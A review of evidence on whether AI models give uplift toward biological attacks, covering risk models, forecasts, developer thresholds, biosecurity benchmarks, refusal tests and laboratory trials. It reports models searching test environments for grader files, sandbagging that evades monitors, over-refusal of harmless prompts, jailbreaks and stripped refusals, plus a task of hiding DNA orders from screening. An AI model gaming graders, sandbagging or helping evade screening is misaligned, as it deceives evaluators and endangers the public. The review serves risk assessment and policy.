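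If one stage is very hard, with a 0.01 chance of success, and the other four stay at 0.3, P drops to 0.000081, or about 1 in 12,000. Doubling the chance of success at two of the easier stages still quadruples P, but only to about 1 in 3,000. Even if AI made all four easier stages certain, P could not exceed 0.01. The hard stage keeps P low but doesn't reduce the proportional increase, so a fourfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting probability.

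This arithmetic assumes that an attacker's chance of success at one stage is independent of their success at the others, which is rarely true of people. Suppose a quarter of attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance at every stage, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is still 0.3. But the skilled quarter would get through all five stages 59 per cent of the time, which brings the overall probability to almost 0.15, about 60 times the figure from multiplying the averages. Doubling the unskilled attackers' chances at every stage would hardly change that total. If real attackers differed this much in skill, a study of novices would miss the group that accounts for nearly all the risk.

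To avoid assuming that the stages are independent, analysts can estimate each type of actor's chance of completing each stage, given that the actor has completed the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the actor completes every stage. However, this method requires experts to answer strange questions, such as how likely a novice who had somehow succeeded in the laboratory would be to complete the next step.

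The calculation also has to account for alternative routes through a stage. If an attacker can pass a stage by either of two independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Anterola and colleagues think that obtaining materials and carrying out the attack both offer such alternatives, so simply multiplying the stage probabilities would underestimate the risk, but they acknowledge that experts disagree about this.

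The same paper fills in the formula for cyberattacks with its own provisional estimates, but gives no values for N or h in biology. Cyber specialists can use breach reports and other records to correct bad estimates. Biology experts can put careful ranges on their estimates, but so few biological attacks are on record that they cannot check those ranges against outcomes. The formula is still useful for showing what an argument leaves out. For example, someone who says that a model is dangerous because it scores very well on a biology exam has addressed only part of P.

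### Is hands-on skill the hard stage?

Laboratory work is the usual candidate for a stage that limits the total risk, because it depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by practising and watching others and find hard to put into words. On this argument, a chatbot can help a novice write a plan, but the novice will still get stuck in the laboratory. History offers some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also attempted biological attacks, which failed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult had spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

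Tacit knowledge includes at least two kinds of knowledge, and AI may affect them differently. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by the company that makes the Claude models, mentions both the subtle visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the parts of a procedure that people never write down. A model may be able to supply the second kind, since much of it could be written down and some of it probably has been, in a thesis or on a forum. It can also give this advice when something goes wrong. Visual judgment and manual skill are much harder to learn from a screen.

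Anthropic tested the objection in 2024 with a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, and the company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many suppose. The pilot is weak evidence because it was small and its tasks were basic. The later trial, with 153 novices and harder tasks, suggests that tacit knowledge is still a barrier, since only 5 to 7 per cent of each group finished all three core tasks.

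In a 2025 analysis that both Chan and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues discuss, Brent and McKelvey argue that specialists overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, because current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology task. This shows that the models give good instructions, but it only partly answers the objection that good instructions are not enough.

The more serious challenge is that laboratory work itself is changing. NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that automated equipment and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. Anterola and colleagues point to systems that connect AI agents to robots and smart glasses and assist people as they work. With smart glasses the advice no longer has to be text, and with a robot the user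 may not need the skill at all. (A cloud laboratory also puts a company between the user and the experiment, and the company can turn a customer away.)

In the large trial, about one novice in 15 succeeded using only the internet. The task is hard for novices, but if millions of people have a similar background, a great many of them could do it. How many of them would also want to kill people is a separate question.

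The tacit-knowledge objection is a good account of novices working alone in 2025, but it is much weaker as a prediction. Anterola and colleagues treat the protection that tacit knowledge provides as a "monitored, time-limited assumption", which seems right and means that someone has to keep checking whether it still holds.

### Putting numbers into a model

Righetti did put numbers into a biological risk model, for one narrow scenario. An individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model has six parameters:

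- how many people have a given level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would be caught or stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people that epidemic would kill.

He estimates these from past cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events. Without further AI progress, his central estimate is a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel would call satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the annual probability rises to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

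Righetti's 90 per cent ranges are wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI advance and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. The top of the range without the advance is above the central estimate with it. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either estimate, because the two calculations share most of their assumptions and an error in the epidemic parameter, for example, would affect both.

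Righetti's result depends heavily on assumptions about motive, which no test of an AI model could confirm. The number of people able to carry out the technical work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because he assumes that newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. He uses a rate of 0.3 attempts per million people per year for people with laboratory doctorates and 0.03 for science graduates. He also assumes that AI would double the graduates' rate, so in his model AI affects the number of attempts as well as their success.

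Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. They were all responding to Righetti's framework, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven separate analyses would have been.

The scenario leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total risk from AI at that level of capability. It is a lower bound only if the estimates inside the scenario are about right. The best reason to build such a model is to make disagreements specific. A critic who thinks attempts are ten times rarer than the model assumes can change that parameter, see the result fall about tenfold, and then argue about how common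 attempts are.

### What forecasters expect

In a forecasting survey, people estimate the overall probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached various capabilities, and again assuming that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

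The median expert's answers were:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, shows that the drop with safeguards is from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. The study's abstract mentions 1.5 per cent close to the 0.4 per cent figure, so readers could easily mistake 1.5 per cent for the starting point. The safeguards on AI were demanding. They included measures to stop users getting around a model's refusals and, according to the summary, a requirement that the most capable models stay closed,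 so that nobody could download them.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers checked this with SecureBio, the group behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this would mean that the experts' estimate should have risen to 1.5 per cent. But people making a conditional forecast have to imagine the condition, and they may judge the risk differently once it is met.

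A later survey suggests that they do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had passed that mark. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline, although the panel was different and the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage.

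Forecasts varied widely around that median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Those two groups would probably support very different policies. The question also covered both accidental and deliberate releases, which combines biosafety with biosecurity, so a government worried about terrorism would have to decide how much of the estimated risk comes from accidents before using the figure.

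Nobody can score a forecast of a very rare event, so Parry and colleagues partly worked around the problem by asking the same people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Most overestimated AI's usefulness. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, with a median of 16 per cent. The 15 most accurate respondents also gave a lower estimate of outbreak risk (0.18 per cent) than the whole group, but the subgroups were small and one trial is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

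Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this convergence as a sign of growing consensus. It may be, but people who have seen each other's answers tend to converge whether or not they have learned anything.

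The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double their estimate. This fits a calculation that breaks the risk into stages, since novices in laboratories account for only part of the danger.

Panels have underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices, so no simple correction would fix both mistakes. Forecasts can also depend on who is on the panel. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament run by the same institute generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biosecurity experts did.

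Righetti's model is not an independent check on the 2025 survey. He is an author of both, he used forecasting data to build the model, and the institute helped him run his review. They give similar baselines partly because they draw on the beliefs of the same small community. A few years without such an epidemic will not show whether those baselines are right.

Legislators can use a forecast to learn what informed people believe, how much they disagree and which findings would change their views, all of which is useful to know before paying for a trial. But they should not treat a median forecast of 0.3 per cent as a measurement in a cost-benefit analysis.

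### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have no reliable estimate of risk, and most use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare the biological thresholds of three leading developers, using policies dated between April 2025 and April 2026. The table condenses the wording they quote.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | Scale of harm |
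|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Google DeepMind, only level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Carry out reference scenarios | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, lower (High) | Novices | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
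| Anthropic, upper (CB-2) | Capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, upper (Critical) | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering without people | Not stated | Not stated |

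All three lower thresholds describe substantial help for people with limited skill or resources, which is the lone-novice threat model. They differ in details that an outside auditor would need. OpenAI compares models with a 2021 baseline, before ChatGPT, so a new model can meet the threshold even if it adds nothing to what last year's model offered. Google DeepMind's threshold is about expected harm, which depends on N and h as well as on the model's abilities, while OpenAI's is about what the model enables a person to do. The same test result could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

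Anterola and colleagues call the agreement at this level "only textual", and Anthropic's documents support them. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that on a literal reading of the upper one, "many models already" give significant help to the actors concerned. Anthropic said that such a reading misses the risks its policy is meant to address and that it would probably revise the wording. The policy also no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a compelling argument that the risk has not significantly increased. That is reasonable given how quickly tests go out of date, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Partly because it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied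 safeguards to some models as a precaution, without establishing that those models had done so.

The upper thresholds are harder to compare because Google DeepMind has no published equivalent, and OpenAI had not published a test for its Critical level when Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The reviewers work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management, and some of them had helped write the standard they used. They also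 graded only documents, so a company got no credit for doing more than it promised. But bias is unlikely to explain a low score for failing to state a number, because readers can look for the number themselves.

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the adjectives with a calculation. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine those estimates thousands of times to show the spread of possible results. Stronger safeguards would follow if the increase in P at the 90th percentile of the simulations passed a limit fixed in advance, perhaps a doubling, and came mainly from the hard stages. The second condition is there because gains in planning alone change little while the later stages remain difficult. They concede that nobody can apply this rule yet, because the estimates for the hard stages do not exist.

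Even a working version would not establish whether a developer had met its legal duties. The companies wrote their thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind, while California's statute sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could therefore help with an attack that the law covers and still fall below a threshold set for a pandemic. In the meantime, developers have to judge their models largely by the available tests, which measure planning and written laboratory knowledge far better than the steps that follow.

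## Tests of models without human users

Most evidence about what AI models can do in biology comes from tests without human users, in which an evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and scores its output. These tests have three main designs.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or marking guide. The score is the share the model gets right, which is usually compared with how PhD-level specialists do on the same questions. Research groups write most of these benchmarks, and developers run them on their own models before release.

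In an agent task, the model uses software tools, such as a programming environment and web search, to make a finished product, such as a DNA design. A program or another AI model checks the product against set criteria. Specialists do the same task within a time limit to provide a human baseline. Research groups, developers and government institutes run these tests.

In expert red-teaming, specialists test a model without a fixed list of questions or tasks. They may judge the quality of its answers, or record how much work it takes to get an answer that the developer's policy forbids. There is usually no human score to compare with. Developers employ or hire red-teamers, and the UK AI Security Institute has its own. Red-teamers can find problems that nobody thought to put in a question set, but their findings depend on who is on the team, so results for different models are hard to compare.

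### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biosecurity question benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, the written troubleshooting test that forecasters in the 2025 survey had to imagine AI passing. Two US research groups, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, developed it, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the test in April 2025 with 322 questions from dozens of PhD-level virologists. The questions, many of which include an image, are about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed. They cover methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

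Virologists with internet access answered questions in their own specialities to set a baseline, and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, better than 94 per cent of the experts.

An expert score of 22 per cent looks strange until one sees the marking scheme. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model or person gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They would get a seven-statement question completely right only 21 per cent of the time. At 89 per cent per statement, they would score 44 per cent. The experts and o3 may therefore have been closer in knowledge than their scores suggest. (Strict marking is defensible, because one bad piece of advice can ruin an experiment.)

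Reflection AI published newer scores in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with its first open-weight model. The company tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in the test's July 2026 revision. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4 per cent, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5 per cent. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52 per cent. The experts scored 21.1 per cent on the same questions.

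The 13-point rise in the best score since April 2025 is not a reliable measure of how much models have improved, because the questions have changed, Reflection AI left out the 172 that use images, and it tested none of the closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For a regulator, it matters more that several models that anyone can download now score more than twice as high as the experts on the text questions.

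### LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse designed it to measure how useful models are to scientists, but developers also use parts of it in safety reports. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model reads about a flawed laboratory procedure and picks the change that would fix it. The Code World Model report used 82 of these questions.

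Multiple-choice questions overstated the models' abilities. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor, often requires models to write their own answers and find the relevant papers or files. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower than on the original test, depending on the model.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks. The tasks were to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin, to disguise the fragments from the software that screens DNA orders, and to program a laboratory robot to join fragments. Each model attempted each task ten times and could earn partial credit.

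| Task | Experts' mean score | Range of models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 33% | 70–100% |
| Evading screening | 22% | 39–78%, among models that mostly answered |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% |

The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Liu and colleagues say this baseline is probably too low. Every task was a coding problem, whereas a biologist designing fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. Only nine to 13 people attempted each task. The results show that the models are good at this work, but are weak evidence that the models are better at it than biologists working in their usual way.

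### Which tests still separate the leading models

A test stops being useful for ranking models when the best ones all get nearly the same score. Reflection AI's results on four question sets show how close the scores of the best open-weight models have become.

| Question set | Questions used | Expert comparison | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3%, 59% |
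| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4%, 55.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61%, 60.7%, then three at 60% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9%, 43.4% |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Five models score within one percentage point of each other, or one question. All 13 models scored higher than the expert comparison. The top score is only 61 per cent, so better models could still score higher, although some of the questions that models still get wrong may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

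The fragment task in ABC-Bench is now too easy to separate the strongest models. Three of Reflection AI's 13 models passed every attempt they completed, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, two models got perfect scores on the robot task. The screening task still separates models, as does World-Class Biology, which requires written answers to advanced research problems.

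### What government testers have published

The fullest official account is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government released on 18 December 2025. It covers models released up to October 2025. The accompanying *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing.

The institute wrote private sets of open-ended questions for biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. PhD-level specialists averaged 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 61 per cent, which is 60 per cent higher than the biologists' average. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, every frontier model the institute tested in 2025 did better than the experts. The most advanced scored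 just over 80 per cent, almost 90 per cent higher than the experts' score of 44 per cent.

The institute also asked models to write laboratory procedures for biological work that could be misused. An AI judge marked the procedures out of ten, and any that scored below five lacked at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible procedures in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. By mid-2025 models also gave better advice than experts on photographs of laboratory problems, such as contaminated samples. Models did less well at designing plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences online but struggled to complete a design, making errors such as putting the pieces in the wrong order.

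These results have the advantage of coming from an institute that sells no models. However, the institute does not name the models it tested or publish the sensitive tasks, so outsiders can follow the trend but cannot check a particular model. The findings also predate every model released in 2026.

Most of what the American institute has published about biology seems to date from before it became CAISI. It joined the UK institute in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Both exercises covered biology, and the American testers used questions from LAB-Bench. The exercises were useful in showing that governments could test models before release, but policymakers can learn very little from them about the models on sale two years later.

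### Ability and willingness

Refusal tests measure whether a model will answer a request, while the tests described so far measure what it can do. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) put 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates to 52 models. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when the user is an ordinary member of the public, because the topics are either potentially catastrophic or legitimate research that is open to misuse. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some sound alarming.

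Models refused between 5.6 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of risky prompts. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Its caution therefore hinders students and researchers, mainly when they ask questions near the boundary between harmless and risky.

A model's refusal rate can change after its release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. Companies can adjust the filters around a model at any time, so a refusal score needs to be reported with the date of the test.

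The score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Marshall and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 47.1 per cent of the risky prompts. Reflection AI, using the same number of prompts from the same March 2026 version, got 61.3 per cent. If both used the standard weights, the difference must come from the settings, the hosting or the graders. Each group used a jury of three AI models to decide what counted as a refusal, and they chose different juries. (Reflection AI's included gpt-oss-120b itself.)

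A regulator needs both kinds of test because each can mislead without the other. A model may answer every dangerous question incorrectly, and BioTIER does not check accuracy. A refusal can also be mistaken for ignorance. Reflection AI marked refusals as wrong answers on the virology and pathogen tests. In ABC-Bench, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at the screening task, so Liu and colleagues could not measure their ability. To measure it, an evaluator needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can provide for a closed model.

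A high refusal score also does not guarantee that a model will withstand a determined user. BioTIER presents each question in a single message, with no follow-up, and includes no attempts to get around refusals. Red-teamers do try to get around them, and by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed to obtain forbidden biological answers rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is a meaningful improvement, particularly against less skilled people.

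This protection largely disappears when anyone can download a model's weights. According to the institute, people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. For example, the open-weight model Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the risky prompts in Reflection AI's tests, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, but it also had the highest score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A copy altered to remove those refusals would still have the knowledge. A regulator should therefore give much more weight to an open-weight model's ability score than to its refusal rate.

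Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The institute describes the evidence for filtering as early and is unsure how well it works in practice. Developers can check with ability tests, but Chan and colleagues warn that a drop in score does not show that a hazardous ability is completely gone or will stay gone.

Strict refusals in one product also do little to reduce risk if a permissive rival is just as capable. Marshall and colleagues found that the least cautious model in their study answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts by itself. For this reason, they want developers to agree on a minimum standard.

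### Should a benchmark score trigger legal duties?

California and the European Union decide which models to regulate largely by the amount of computing used to train them. A legislature could instead use a benchmark score, which is much more closely related to how dangerous a model is. For example, it could require a fuller assessment of any model that outscores virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

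Benchmarks have some advantages for policymakers. They are cheap, since even the human baseline for ABC-Bench cost only about $7,000 in fees, at $200 per completed task. They are also fast enough that Marshall and colleagues could run every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Anyone with access to the questions and the model can repeat the test, which matters if a company wants to challenge the result.

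Saturation, the most familiar objection to these tests, matters less for a regulatory trigger, which only has to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. A test that cannot rank the leading models may still do that. But a threshold at expert level no longer separates models. All 13 open-weight models pass it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and even Code World Model, which was built for programming, roughly matched the experts on the pathogen and virology tests. A law with that threshold would cover nearly every large model. Legislators may want that, but then they hardly need the test. Test designers have responded with harder tests, such as *LABBench2*. That works if a regulator can update the list of tests, but not if a statute names one version.

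Developers may also train models on the test questions, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked onto the internet. Designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private and issuing revised versions. Marshall and colleagues give BioTIER only to legitimate evaluators, and have held back some prompts to detect models that have learned the rest. But secrecy makes it harder for the public or a court to judge whether a test is fair.

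Companies normally benefit from a high score on a biology test, but if a high score triggered costly legal duties, they would benefit from a low one. Training on the test would then mainly be a risk for refusal scores, which companies would still want to be high. For ability scores, regulators should worry more about tests that understate what the model can do.

That can easily happen by accident. Some models in Reflection AI's tests copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the marking software would have treated those answers as missing if the company had not noticed. The same model also behaves very differently with different tools, so *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse pathogen genomes, treats the model and its tools as separate variables. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent on the screening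 task, but 51.6 per cent when Reflection AI took its best attempt out of three on each problem. An attacker could also try several times, although they would need a way to tell which attempt was best.

Evaluators can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by testing each model with several sets of tools, reporting the best result as well as the average, and publishing the settings. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

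A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Beam and Inkling 1T searched their test environments for files that might reveal how the grader worked. They found nothing useful, and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score on the fragment task without such a search, so this probably did not affect the results much. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be more serious. The UK institute found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors. By December 2025 it had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task, so the absence of cases is only mildly reassuring. For now, evaluators can read the records of a model's actions during a test, as Reflection AI did, and look for signs of sandbagging.

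The hardest objection to answer is that describing laboratory work is different from doing it. Liu and colleagues tested this for the robot task by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot, while a human assistant set up the equipment and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, possibly because it had to keep correcting its program until the program ran. So a test on a computer can understate what a model achieves in practice. But this was a routine procedure using a commercial kit, in a laboratory with a trained person present.

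A trial with 153 novices, however, found no significant overall benefit from using models, even though models had already outscored experts on written virology questions. Chan and colleagues would let benchmark results count towards a legal threshold if there is also evidence that the results reflect experimental ability. This condition is sensible, but the evidence takes months to collect, so a regulator that waited for it would lose the speed that makes benchmarks attractive. Regulators would do better to use a high score to trigger the slower and more expensive studies, because benchmark scores are too weak a basis for keeping a model off the market or declaring it safe.

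## Controlled trials with human participants

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers recruit people with the traits they care about, such as little laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets a model and the internet, the control group gets only the internet, and everyone attempts the same tasks.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more capable than people who don't, and might do better anyway. If a computer assigns people at random, the groups differ only by luck, and statisticians can work out how big a difference luck is likely to produce. Careful researchers also register their main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They don't tell the graders which group each piece of work came from, although the participants know whether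 they have a chatbot.

Some trials report their results as an odds ratio, which makes a gain look bigger than the ratio of success rates does. If success rises from 5 to 18 per cent, the success rate is 3.6 times as high, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 4.2 times as high.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Bad advice from a model can slow people down.

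### Planning studies

In the first trials, participants worked only on paper. In 2024 RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from summer 2023. According to the summary by Gupta and colleagues, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time). The same year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

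Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights later ran a much larger planning study with 527 participants and an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. In the biology part, 139 people with a little college biology spent six hours planning an attack, and 49 of them had the model from the start. Half of the other 90 returned for a second day to revise their plans with the model's help.

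Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. To show material uplift, the model had to raise at least one score by a tenth of its scale, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. None of the biological scores met this standard. The rule is strict because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but added little to existing ones would not meet it.

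The grades are also uncertain, because experts disagree and nobody can test the plans by carrying them out. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon as intended, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them 25 per cent.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a small trial that tested laboratory work instead of planning (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The team recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to insert DNA into common laboratory bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the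 body turns into insulin.

On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one in the control group. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three in the control group had finished, and a chemical test found proinsulin in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two in the control group. These results favour ChatGPT, but the numbers are far too small to show whether it helped. If it made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the later totals partly reflect human advice.

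The team's observations of participants are more informative. In early practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, which often gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance, partly because regulators do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is useful for designing safeguards. But applying a law with a capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, and description alone cannot show whether a difference such as three successes with the model and one without it is due to the model or to chance.

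### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a trial with 153 novices, the largest of its kind when the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models before a statistician assigned them to groups.

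The researchers set five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

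Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the model group finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

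Only nine people finished the core sequence, so after seeing the results the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent.

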